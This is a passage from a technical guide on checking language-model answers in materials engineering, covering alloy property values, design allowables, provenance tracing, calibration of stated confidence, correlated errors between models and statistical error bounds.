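*Evaluating the Role of Model Size in Agentic AI* (Ying, Grandi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six models from the open Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used the same four prompts and added an agent that could search Wikipedia. The models again rated materials higher than the experts did, and without search their scores again varied less. The largest model, scoring all nine material families together, had the lowest error, although a model with 3 billion parameters came close. Model size had no statistically significant effect.

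The agent's scores varied even more than the experts' did. Its average z-score was the second closest to zero of the five methods because scores that were too high offset scores that were too low, but its absolute error was the largest. An engineer who looked only at the z-score would have chosen a method whose scores were often far too high or far too low. Many of the searches also returned irrelevant text, so the result is weak evidence about how an agent with access to a good materials database would perform. Ying and colleagues ran each method only once, and they had to exclude the 14-billion-parameter model from most of the analysis because 94% of its agent runs failed.

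The main pattern therefore held for a second generation of models, but those models are also old now. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison with a model from 2026.

Newer work on related tasks gives some reason to remain cautious. *OmniMatBench* (2026) tested 13 models that accept both text and images on questions from 19 fields of materials science, and most scored below 0.30 overall. They did better on metallic materials and welding than on metallurgical engineering or the moulding of composites, where answers depend more on procedures and specialised formulas. *From Blind Guess to Informed Judgment* (2026) attributes models' poor scoring of candidates to a lack of materials-specific criteria and trains models on expert rules to supply those criteria. However, its reference scores for the test alloys are averages from two other language models, so a good result shows agreement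 with those models, not necessarily with experts or measurements.

A model's pick from a list can also be hard to interpret. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models were given steel compositions with known yield strengths and picked the most promising candidate from a numbered list of untested ones. They had to reply with only the candidate's number. A candidate's position in the list should not affect the choice, but an engineer cannot tell from the number alone whether it did.

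### Familiar materials

None of the survey studies directly measures a bias towards familiar materials, because the prompts listed the nine materials to consider. In practice, an engineer usually asks an open question and the model suggests the materials. It is more likely to suggest an alloy that appears in thousands of its training documents than a recent one with a single data sheet. Grandi and colleagues suspect that a similar influence is behind the near-constant scores.

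People have this bias too. Ying and colleagues note that designers with uncertain requirements often fall back on materials they know or copy the material of an existing product. Familiarity also has advantages for a high-stress part, since a well-known alloy usually has more test data, more suppliers and a longer service record. The bias does harm when the model omits a better candidate and the engineer never learns that it existed. The engineer can find the omission only through a search that doesn't start from the model's list, not by reviewing that list more carefully.

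### Writing the request

A request for the hot beam might read:

> A solid square beam, 500 mm long and fixed at one end, carries a steady 2,000 N at its free end. It works in dry air at 200 °C for 5,000 hours. The side of the square may be any size up to 30 mm. Minimise the mass, with a factor of safety of 1.5 on the yield strength at 200 °C. List ten candidate alloys, each with its heat treatment and what would exclude it. List any requirement missing from this brief.

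The numbers give software limits it can apply. With a side of 30 mm, the material needs a yield strength of at least 6 × 1.5 × 1,000,000 / 30³ = 333 MPa at 200 °C, so any weaker alloy fails, whatever its density. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) supports this approach in robotics. When models chose robot components directly, none of the 30 resulting designs could be shown to meet the constraints of the finished engineering model, though this does not prove that they violated them. In the alternative approach, the language model helped write the constraints and objectives, which engineers could inspect and correct before an optimiser chose the components. Choosing robot parts differs from choosing an alloy, but the study also found that different engineering assumptions changed which designs were feasible, much as a fixed height changes the best beam material.

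The engineer asks for all the candidates in one request so that the model compares them. If the model's ranking will influence the choice, the engineer should shuffle the list and ask again, because the order of the list should not change the ranking. A better option is to ignore the model's ranking and use a program to calculate the index from checked property values.

Asking the model what would exclude each material works against its tendency to overrate candidates. A good answer would mention the 200 °C limit for 7075, and perhaps the price or the difficulty of machining for titanium. These reasons need evidence. For example, MaterialMind, a hackathon project in *From Knowledge to Action*, retrieves technical literature, ranks materials on performance, stability, cost and availability, and cites the page behind each recommendation. The engineer can set the weight of each factor, but hard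 limits should come first, or a low price could compensate for a temperature that the material can't withstand.

The engineer then screens a materials database independently, using the same limits: a maximum service temperature above 200 °C and a yield strength of at least 333 MPa at that temperature. A program ranks the remaining alloys by the index. If an alloy appears only on the model's list, either it fails a limit or the database lacks the relevant value, since a filter may drop a material with an empty field without warning. If an alloy appears only in the database results, the engineer can ask the model what would exclude it. The answer may identify a real problem that the database doesn't record, such as poor weldability, or the model may simply have left the alloy out.

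The engineer can run another quick test by changing 200 °C to 20 °C in a fresh conversation and asking again. High-strength aluminium alloys should move up the list. If the same names come back in the same order with the same praise, the model has probably not used the temperature, and its list is no more useful than a list of well-known alloys.

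## Checking the property values a model supplies

To rank alloys or calculate a factor of safety, an engineer needs property values that apply to the metal in the part. A language model will supply a value for almost any alloy. A real value that belongs to different metal or different conditions is much harder to notice than an absurd one, such as a yield strength of 5,000 MPa for aluminium.

For example, a model asked for the yield strength of 7075 aluminium could correctly answer 503 MPa (typical for T6), 470 MPa (the minimum for thin T6 sheet), 469 MPa (an allowable from Tan's wing spar) or 435 MPa (T73). The table shows what can happen when a value is used in the wrong calculation.

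| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heat treatment | 503 MPa (T6) for a part in the T73 condition, listed at 435 MPa | Strength 16% too high |
| Product form | The minimum for sheet 1.5 to 3 mm thick, for a 26 mm bar | No guarantee for the bar |
| Direction | Strength along a rolled plate, for a load through its thickness | Often too high |
| Temperature | Strength at 200 °F (93 °C), for a part at 200 °C | Usually too high |
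| Unit | A toughness of 50 MPa√m, labelled as 50 ksi√in | Toughness 10% too high |
| Typical value | 503 MPa, where the allowable is 469 MPa | Strength 7% too high |

Mixing up units of strength is usually easy to spot, because 1 ksi (a thousand pounds per square inch) is 6.9 MPa. The two common units of fracture toughness, ksi√in and MPa√m, differ by only 10%, so a value looks reasonable in either. The tolerable crack length is proportional to the square of the toughness, so reading a value in MPa√m as ksi√in overstates that length by 21%.

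Small errors can also combine. If the T73 allowable is below its typical value by the same proportion as in Tan's spar, using 503 MPa for a T73 part overstates the guaranteed strength by 24%, which is enough to make a calculated yield margin of 0.2 negative in reality.

### Typical values and design allowables

Bars made to the same specification differ in strength, and about half of them are weaker than the average. Aerospace engineers therefore take strengths from the Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) handbook, which the research organisation Battelle publishes. Rubadue (2015), in *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties*, defines its three kinds of value:

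- **A-basis:** at least 99% of the material should equal or exceed this strength, with 95% confidence. If the specification's minimum is lower, the A-basis value is that minimum.
- **B-basis:** at least 90% of the material should equal or exceed this strength, with 95% confidence.
- **S-basis:** the minimum in the material's specification, or a value based on it.

The 99% and 90% are the shares of the material meant to exceed the stated strength, and the 95% is a confidence level that allows for the limited number of tests. If many laboratories each tested their own random sample and calculated a 99% value, about 95% of them would get a strength that at least 99% of the material exceeds.

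When strengths follow a bell curve, the calculation is

value = mean − k × standard deviation

The tolerance factor k depends on the number of tests n and the share of material that must exceed the value. The factor equals t/√n, where t is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The noncentrality parameter is 2.326√n for a share of 99% and 1.282√n for 90%.

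Suppose 30 tests have a mean of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa. The factors are 3.064 and 1.777, so the two values are

99%: 500 − 3.064 × 20 = 439 MPa

90%: 500 − 1.777 × 20 = 464 MPa

An engineer who used the mean instead of the 99% value would overstate the strength by 14%. More tests raise the 99% value even if the mean and standard deviation stay the same, because a larger sample needs a smaller allowance for sampling error.

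| Number of tests | k for 99% | 99% value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.981 | 420 MPa |
| 30 | 3.064 | 439 MPa |
| 100 | 2.68 | 446 MPa |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 451 MPa |
| Unlimited | 2.326 | 453 MPa |

The example shows only the arithmetic, since 30 tests are too few for an A- or B-basis value in the handbook. According to Rubadue, metal strengths do not follow a bell curve and often differ significantly between producers. The handbook requires at least 100 tests from 10 heats (separate melts) and 10 lots. Analysts fit the results with curves that can be lopsided. If no curve fits, the handbook requires at least 299 tests. The chance that 299 random tests all miss the weakest 1% of the material is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Analysts can therefore be 95% confident that at least 99% of the material is as strong as the lowest result or stronger, whatever the shape of the strength distribution.

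US rules for large aeroplanes (eCFR, *Material strength properties and material design values*) require the 99% level where the failure of a single member would make the component lose its structural integrity. The 90% level is enough where other members would safely carry the load if one failed. The rules also require designers to consider temperature and moisture where their effects are significant.

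Even an A-basis value may need adjusting for the part. The US Federal Aviation Administration's draft policy *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* distinguishes a material allowable, which describes the bulk metal, from a design value, which describes the finished part, with its holes, notches and surface finish, in its service environment. The allowables in the MMPDS handbook are not adjusted for these factors.

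The draft also helps engineers catch one kind of invented figure. In 2024 the handbook gained a second volume for 3D-printed metals and other unconventional materials, but that edition contains no allowables or strength data. If a model cites the 2024 edition of this volume for the strength of a printed alloy, the citation is false. Later editions should include such data, though applicants will still have to show that their own machines and processes produce equivalent metal.

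### Rewording, units and repeated answers

An engineer can test a property value that a model gives from memory by asking for it again in other words or units. In *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such changes with 113 multiple-choice questions from a first-year university course. They mixed units, reordered sentences, replaced technical terms with synonyms, and added either an irrelevant story or irrelevant technical figures. In one question, 32 g of sugar became 0.032 kg, and the answer options were in pounds and milligrams.

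OpenAI's GPT-4o still answered more than 80% of easy questions correctly after every change except mixed units. On harder questions, mixed units, reordered sentences and extra technical figures reduced accuracy the most. The irrelevant story, about a late school bus, seemed to improve GPT-4o's answers to the harder questions.

The notation used for a chemical formula can affect a model's answers as much as the wording of the question. In *Crystalyse*, Nduma, Park and Walsh (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge whether 2,087 chemical compositions were plausible. It was right 64.5% of the time when formulas were written without spaces (CaTiO₃) and 89.4% when they were written with spaces (Ca Ti O₃). A conventional program that applies chemical rules scored 90.8% with either notation.

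Wang and colleagues also asked models to predict a steel's yield strength from its composition, after showing them up to 25 other steels with known strengths. With the 25 most similar steels as examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average error of 80.5 MPa. With the 25 least similar, it often gave the same few strengths whatever the composition. Even the 80.5 MPa error is too large for a high-stress part, since it exceeds the difference between the mean and the 99% value in the earlier example. Composition alone is also a weak predictor of yield strength, as the T6 and T73 versions of 7075 show.

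Repeated values also appeared in Rubungo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4Mat-Bench*, a test of crystal properties with about two million structures. It compared general chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with two small language models trained for property prediction, LLM-Prop (35 million parameters) and MatBERT (109 million). For each property, the score was

score = average error from always guessing the mean / average error of the model

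A score of 1 is no better than guessing the mean, and a good predictor should reach at least 5. On data from the Materials Project, a public database, the chat models scored between 0.5 and 0.8 when given a chemical formula and five examples. LLM-Prop scored 4.4 and MatBERT 5.3. LLM-Prop reached 9.1 when given a written description of the crystal. The chat models often returned the same value for different crystals, and sometimes returned no value.

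The comparison has limits. The small models had trained on the benchmark's data, whereas the chat models saw at most five examples. Rubungo and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models of the time, and the properties came from simulations of crystals, not tests on engineering alloys.

Both studies are now too old for their scores to show how accurate a 2026 model is. The low scores in *OmniMatBench* suggest that materials questions are still difficult, but they do not give an error rate for alloy strengths. An engineer can easily check any model for these failures by asking for the same property in MPa and ksi, or for several alloys known to differ. Conflicting answers show that something is wrong, although a model can also repeat a wrong number consistently.

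### Tracing each number to a source

Provenance enforcement means withholding any property value that software cannot trace to a source. Crystalyse, an agent for designing inorganic crystals, is built to do this in six steps:

1. The model calls a tool, such as a program that calculates the energy of a crystal.
2. Separate software records each value the tool returns, with its unit, the tool's name, the time and a hash, a short code that identifies the underlying data and changes if the data change.
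3. The model writes its answer.
4. A program called the render gate finds the numbers in the answer and sorts them into material properties, derived values, literature values, explanatory numbers, statistics and unclassified numbers.
5. The gate looks for each material property among the recorded values, allowing a difference of 0.001 for rounding.
6. If it finds no match, it blocks the property.

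In the published tests, the gate logged violations but did not block them. Nduma and colleagues checked the answers to 50 prompts and found none with an untraced material property, whether taken directly from a tool or invented. Seven answers contained other untraced numbers, such as results of legitimate arithmetic, which the gate cannot yet trace back to their inputs. With none of these material-property failures in 50 prompts, their true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

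The provenance gate blocked nothing, so it cannot have eliminated invented properties, although the paper credits it with doing so. The more likely reasons the model stopped inventing them are its access to tools and its instructions to calculate a value or decline to give one. In a separate test of eight scenarios, the gate raised eight alarms, all false, partly because it misread a zero written as "+0". Blocking the flagged values would have hidden correct ones.

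In another test, Nduma and colleagues gave the agent 28 prompts designed to make it fail, and its pass rate rose from 57% to 86% as they revised its instructions. The prompts also covered dangerous materials and physically impossible requests, so the rate does not measure the accuracy of property values. The pass rate may also overstate how well the agent handles new prompts, because the researchers used the same 28 to find and correct its weaknesses.

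A traced value can still be inaccurate. Crystalyse calculated that diamond is 9 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom less stable than the most stable form of carbon, while the measured difference from graphite is about 15 to 30 meV. The calculated value has a complete record and would pass the gate. Two runs on the same potassium-yttrium-zirconium oxide gave traceable but different energies, 65 and 51 meV per atom, because one run found a more stable crystal structure.

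The gate also cannot detect when a real value is applied to the wrong condition, because its record has no field for heat treatment, product form, direction, test temperature or statistical basis. If a similar system retrieved 503 MPa from a 7075-T6 data sheet and the model used it for a T73 part at 200 °C, the number would still match the record. For structural alloys, the record needs those fields, and a program has to compare each one with the part's requirements. A blank field should count as a failure.

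### Values from papers and data sheets

When a model takes a value from a document, it can choose the wrong row, miss a footnote or lose a decimal point. The record would then cite the right document but contain the wrong number. Data sheets often print yield strength next to ultimate strength, the stress at which the material breaks. A stainless steel in one of Wang and colleagues' exam questions has a yield strength of 292 MPa and an ultimate strength of 688 MPa, so reading the wrong column would more than double the recorded yield strength.

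Related but irrelevant text can also mislead a model. Wang and colleagues added one sentence about a different material to the descriptions that LLM-Prop used to predict an electronic property, and its average error rose by 39%. Adding an unrelated story about a bus hardly changed the error. This result does not give an error rate for extraction, because LLM-Prop was predicting a property rather than copying one from a page. But a model extracting a value from a table of similar alloys also sees related information about other materials.

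For one high-stress part, a person can open the source document and compare the value. A company that extracts thousands of values can check a random sample. If 299 randomly chosen values all match their sources, the extraction error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the 299 strength tests. This check doesn't detect errors in the sources themselves.

A journal may also retract a paper after publishing it. A model trained before the retraction may still repeat the paper's figures, and a copy saved in a retrieval system will look unchanged. The engineer should check the publisher's current page for a retraction or correction. If the value came from a review article or database, the engineer should check the paper that reported the original measurement.

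### Checking one number

Suppose a model gives 503 MPa as the yield strength of 7075-T6 for the room-temperature beam in the previous section, a 26 mm square bar that carries the whole load alone. An engineer could check the figure as follows:

1. **Specify the number before asking for it.** The beam needs the yield strength of 7075-T6 bar of that thickness, along its length, at 20 °C, in MPa and on an A-basis. Bending stretches one side of the beam and compresses the other, so it needs values for both tension and compression.
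2. **Ask for the exact source.** The model should name the document, edition, table and row. Without these, its figure is only a hint about where to look.
3. **Open the source and compare every item.** The 503 MPa fails here, because the data sheet gives a typical value and not an A-basis one. The engineer also checks that the edition is current and nobody has retracted the data.
4. **Convert units with a program.** The record keeps the original number and unit beside the converted value.
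5. **Compare a second source with its own test data.** Two websites that copy the same data sheet count as one source. Any difference needs an explanation, such as another thickness or heat treatment.
6. **Adjust the allowable for the part.** The engineer decides what to deduct for holes, surface finish and service conditions.
7. **Lock the approved value.** A program confirms that the calculation or simulation file contains that value and no other.

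If the correct allowable were 469 MPa, as for the flange of Tan's spar, a beam sized with 503 MPa would have a factor of safety of 1.4 instead of the required 1.5. Its sides would have to increase from 26.2 to 26.8 mm. The correction is small, but an engineer who skipped step 3 would not know to make it.

If no published value matches the specification, the engineer can choose a material with better data or test the metal. The aeroplane rules in the eCFR allow a higher design value if the manufacturer tests a specimen of each item before use and confirms that the item is strong enough.

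## Finding out how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted

Tracing every property value to its source takes time, so an engineer may want to check only the values that seem uncertain. That works only if some signal separates wrong values from right ones. One possible signal is the confidence stated in the model's answer, for example "503 MPa, plus or minus 15". The engineer can also ask the same model the question several times, or ask several models, and see how much the answers vary. These signals are easy to collect, but each of them can make a wrong answer look reliable.

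### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence, about 180 should be correct. For numerical answers, the model gives a range, and coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. Ranges given with 90% confidence should have coverage near 90%.

Coverage alone rewards useless answers, since "between 0 and 10,000 MPa" contains the yield strength of any alloy. The interval score also takes width into account, and lower is better:

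score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside it

Here α is the share of ranges allowed to miss the true value, which is 0.1 for 90% ranges. If the true strength is 503 MPa, a range of 480 to 520 MPa scores 40, its width. A range of 495 to 500 MPa is narrower but misses by 3, so it scores 5 + 20 × 3 = 65.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the silver deficit in 2025, and asked for ranges that would contain the true answer 90% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained it 79.1% of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2 managed only 61.5%. Forecasting is a different task from recalling a data sheet, but other work also finds that models are often overconfident. According to *Position* (2026), reinforcement learning, which trains a model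 by rewarding good answers, can make overconfidence worse.

An engineer can widen the ranges using cases with known answers. Suppose a model has estimated the strength of 99 alloys and stated an uncertainty for each. The engineer divides the size of each error by the stated uncertainty, sorts the 99 ratios and takes the 90th smallest. If that ratio is 2.4, future ranges should extend 2.4 times the stated uncertainty to each side. They will contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new alloys resemble the 99. This method, called conformal calibration, brought the coverage of three small models close to the stated levels in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025). The method corrects the width of the ranges but cannot show which answers are wrong.

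### Repeated answers from one model

The 25-model test in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* shows whether a model's numerical answer is reliable when it stays the same across ten repeats. Two of the four tasks had numerical answers: the bandgap, which is the energy an electron needs before a material can conduct, and the dielectric constant, which describes a material's response to an electric field. The other two had answers in words, which the paper calls symbolic. In one, the model assigned a compound to one of seven crystal systems, and in the other it supplied missing facts from a materials database.

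Each model answered every question ten times at a setting that keeps randomness low. The researchers also fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on examples of a task, and repeated the test. They measured variation by response entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give zero. Seven answers of 503 and three of 435 give 0.61, and ten different answers give 2.30. The formula ignores the size of a difference, so 503 and 504 count as no more alike than 503 and 200. For numbers, the standard deviation is usually more informative.

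The table shows the accuracy results. The numerical errors are root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared error), which give extra weight to large mistakes.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Best model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Bandgap | Error of 1.3 eV for GPT-4.1, 2.2 eV for Llama-2-13B | Error of 0.70 eV |
| Dielectric constant | Error of 5.4 to 29 | Error of 1.8 |
| Crystal system | 13 to 39% correct | 66% correct |
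| Missing facts | 2 to 6% correct | 68% correct |

On the symbolic tasks, the untuned models were mostly wrong and their answers varied widely, so the variation was a useful warning of error. Fine-tuning reduced the entropy, a measure of this variation, by 25 to 99% while accuracy rose. On the numerical tasks, the untuned models gave nearly the same number each time, but it was often far from the true value. Fine-tuning made the numbers more accurate but increased the variation in some models and reduced it in others. For example, GPT-4o's entropy on bandgaps nearly doubled.

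The low-randomness setting makes repeated answers more alike, but it can't fully explain the steady numbers, because the symbolic answers varied under the same setting. A model may also consistently favor one wrong answer, which *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes as a source of agreement between runs. The models in the materials study are now old, and they were given only a chemical formula, which does not fully determine either property. The error figures therefore don't apply to a current model asked about a well-documented alloy. The warning about steady numbers still matters for a question about yield strength, because the answer is a number. Repeating a question may be more useful when the answer is a heat treatment or an alloy name.

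### Uncertainty that the model states

In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on four sets of molecules. One set had measurements of how readily each molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, two had measurements of how strongly it blocks a particular enzyme, and the last, ESOL, had measurements of its solubility in water. Each model was given 30 to 1,000 molecules with known values and then predicted the values for 150 others, three times each. With every prediction it stated an uncertainty of one standard deviation, meaning that the measured value should fall within that distance of the prediction about 68% of the time.

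Busch and colleagues then compared the order of the stated uncertainties with the order of the actual errors. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. On the three sets the models showed no sign of having memorised, the correlation was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46. Conventional statistical models trained on the same molecules did about as well. With 150 molecules, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction.

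A correlation of this size can help an engineer decide what to check first. On one of the enzyme sets, keeping only the half of a language model's predictions with the smallest stated uncertainties typically reduced its error by 16 to 32%. The same selection reduced the error of TabPFN, a conventional predictor for tables of data, by 33 to 51%. Neither reduction is large enough to justify using the remaining predictions unchecked in a high-stress part.

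The stated uncertainty was still a better guide to the errors than the spread of the three repeated answers, which ranked the errors better in only 8 of the 126 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples. The spread might have done better with more repeats.

Busch and colleagues did not assess calibration on the three clean sets, so their correlations do not show whether a stated "plus or minus 15" is wide enough. They do give calibration figures for ESOL, where six of the seven models could recall published values. The table divides the root-mean-square error by the stated uncertainty, molecule by molecule, so a ratio above 1 means the uncertainties were too small. A molecule counts as recalled if at least one of the seven models reproduced its published value.

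| Model | All 150 molecules | 63 recalled | 50 never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.76 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The published values of the other 37 molecules had too few digits to show whether a model had recalled them. Sonnet 5.5 appears cautious over all 150 molecules, but its uncertainties were too small on the molecules that no model recalled. An engineer who tests a model on 7075 aluminium and other well-known alloys could likewise find it cautious, and then rely on that result for an alloy with one obscure data sheet.

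### Confidence from token probabilities

Some software also reports the probability of each token in an answer. Ozawa, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Scale-Dependent Input Representation and Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Materials Property Prediction*, tested whether those probabilities reveal errors. They fine-tuned two small open models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 125,000 crystals. The models then predicted bandgap and formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, for about 10,000 others. The confidence measure was

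mean NLL = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

where the p values are the probabilities of the k tokens that make up the whole-number part of the answer. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, so a low value means high confidence.

Before fine-tuning, the measure had no clear relation to the error. Afterwards, low values tended to accompany small errors, and discarding the predictions with high values reduced the average error for formation energy. Ozawa and colleagues show this trend in plots but don't give a correlation. They also explored the cut-off on the test data, but advise users to set it on separate cases.

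When the digits after the decimal point were included, the most confident predictions were no longer always the most accurate. The confidence measure therefore depends on how a property is written, and it may not work for strengths in MPa. CGCNN, a specialised neural network for crystals, was also more accurate than the best fine-tuned language model, with an average error in formation energy of 0.042 eV per atom against 0.124.

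### Asking several models

Suppose two models each answer 10% of multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors were independent, they would choose the same wrong option on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.3% of questions and both be right on 81%. When they agreed, they would be wrong only about once in 240 times, so a second opinion would be very valuable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that different models' errors are far from independent. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the rate of agreement when both were wrong was 42%, against 13% by chance.

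Now suppose that the second model errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, a figure chosen for illustration, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. They then share a wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3% of questions and are both right on 85%, so about one agreement in 29 is wrong.

Choosing models from different companies reduces their shared errors only modestly. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points in the larger comparison and about 2 in the smaller one. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so an engineer who uses the two most accurate models may get the least independent answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same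 one.

A larger panel does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. Panels can still help when their members make different errors, according to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), but no measure of agreement can detect an error that every member makes.

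None of these studies concerned alloy properties. An open question about a strength has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so two models would rarely give the same wrong answer by chance. But a common cause could easily lead them to the same one. For example, if the typical value of 503 MPa is widely published on the web and the design allowable is in a paid handbook, several models asked for the allowable may all answer 503. An engineer can therefore treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, but should still check the source when the models agree.

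### Setting a threshold from known cases

A company that needs thousands of strength values for early screening may still want to accept some without checking them individually. This is Tan's statistically calibrated admission. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the aim as releasing as many answers as possible while controlling the error rate among those released, and sending the rest to a person.

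The company first defines what counts as an error, for example a strength more than 2% above the value in the source document. It then collects cases with known answers that resemble the future work in alloy class, property, heat treatment and wording. The property matters because skill on one task is weak evidence of skill on another. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, models fine-tuned on bandgaps were no better at identifying crystal systems than untuned ones.

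Suppose the company has 400 such cases and randomly splits them in half. On the first half, the engineers try several limits on the stated uncertainty and settle on 10 MPa. They then apply that limit unchanged to the second half, where 120 answers fall within it and one of those is wrong. The observed error rate is 0.8%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.9% (the 95% upper confidence bound). The limit is therefore good enough if the company can tolerate a 5% error rate, but not if it needs 1%.

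The second half is necessary because one of the many possible limits may show no errors by luck. If the result is disappointing and the engineers adjust the limit, they need to test it on new cases rather than reuse the same 200.

### What a test without errors proves

The calculation behind the 299 strength tests works for any number of cases. If all n independent cases come out right, the highest error rate p still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

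(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If all 60 answers are correct, p is 4.9%. A model that gets about one answer in 20 wrong would still get all 60 right about one time in 20. The table gives the number of accepted cases needed to rule out a given error rate.

| Error rate to rule out | No errors in the test | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
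| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 6,290 |

Looking up 3,000 cases takes 150 hours at three minutes each. That may be worthwhile for a company that will use the model on tens of thousands of values. For a single high-stress part, opening the source document is far quicker.

The usual textbook formula for a margin of error is not a good substitute for the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the figures above when used one-sided. The textbook formula multiplies 1.96 by √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the sample size, so a test without errors gets a margin of zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that this formula performs badly in small samples. Clopper–Pearson intervals always contained the true error rate at least as often as their stated confidence level.

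The cases must also be independent, so ten repetitions of one question count as one case. If a test consists of 12 alloys with five rewordings each, and for each alloy the model gets all five right or all five wrong, the 60 answers amount to only 12 cases. This raises the bound from 4.9% to 22%. The bound also does not measure the size of an error, so a rare mistake could be a strength 2% too high or twice the true value.

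### New alloys and updated models

A bound calculated from known cases applies only to new cases of the same kind. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measured what happens when the new cases differ, using a world model, software that predicts the results of actions. Ranges designed to contain 95% of the true values contained 95.3% of them under the original conditions. Coverage fell to 89.5%, 81.3% and 70.9% as the conditions moved further from the original ones in three steps.

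Giving more weight to the known cases that resembled the new ones restored the coverage. But at the largest shift, the 500 weighted cases gave only about as much information as 73 unweighted ones. If a test found no errors, this smaller effective sample would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 0.6% to about 4%. Weighting also needs at least some similar cases, so a threshold set on wrought aluminium has no established error rate for 3D-printed nickel alloys, however many aluminium values were correct.

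The problem is hard to avoid in materials work because testing a model on known cases requires verified values, and the alloys that have them are often the well-published ones. Engineers may want a model's help most with alloys that have little published data, where the ESOL results suggest that its uncertainties are least reliable. A company can reduce the problem by testing the model on the company's own unpublished measurements, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

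An update to the model can also invalidate the bound. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* repeated the same bandgap questions with the same prompts over 18 months. The largest departure from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average error was 1.9 eV, so its error shifted by about 0.8 eV. The researchers trace this shift to a new version of GPT-4o that OpenAI put behind the same service on 20 November 2024. A test passed the day before would not have covered the new version.

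A single check covers only the model version tested on that date. The company should repeat the full test after any announced change to the model, the prompt or the documents the model retrieves. Between full tests, it can rerun a fixed set of known cases before each batch of work. A set of 60 independent cases has a 95% chance of showing at least one error if the error rate has risen to 5%, but only a 45% chance if it has risen to 1%, so it can miss small increases. An open model that the company stores and runs itself will not change without notice, but the error bound from its test still doesn't apply to a new class of alloy.

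## Testing whether a model rejects an overloaded design

A model can start from correct property values and still return results for a design that cannot exist. Consider a steel beam 6 m long that rests on a support at each end and carries a load P at its centre. The largest bending moment is P × 6 / 4. As the load grows, the steel at the top and bottom of the section yields first, and yielding then spreads inwards until the whole section has yielded. The moment at that point is the plastic moment, the most the section can resist. It equals the yield strength times the plastic section modulus. With 275 MPa and 500 cm³ it is 137.5 kN·m, and the beam then folds at its centre as if it had a hinge there. The load that causes this collapse is

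P = 4 × 137.5 / 6 = 91.7 kN

Suppose an engineer asks a model what stress remains in the beam after a load of 110 kN is applied and removed. The beam would collapse before reaching that load, which is 20% above its limit, so the question has no valid answer. The usual method still produces a number. It starts with the 275 MPa of tension at the lower surface and subtracts the stress that the same moment would cause in a beam that never yields. With an elastic section modulus of 440 cm³, a typical proportion for an I-beam, that stress is 165 kN·m / 440 cm³ = 375 MPa. The result is a plausible 100 MPa of compression.

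### Problems at a known distance from the limit

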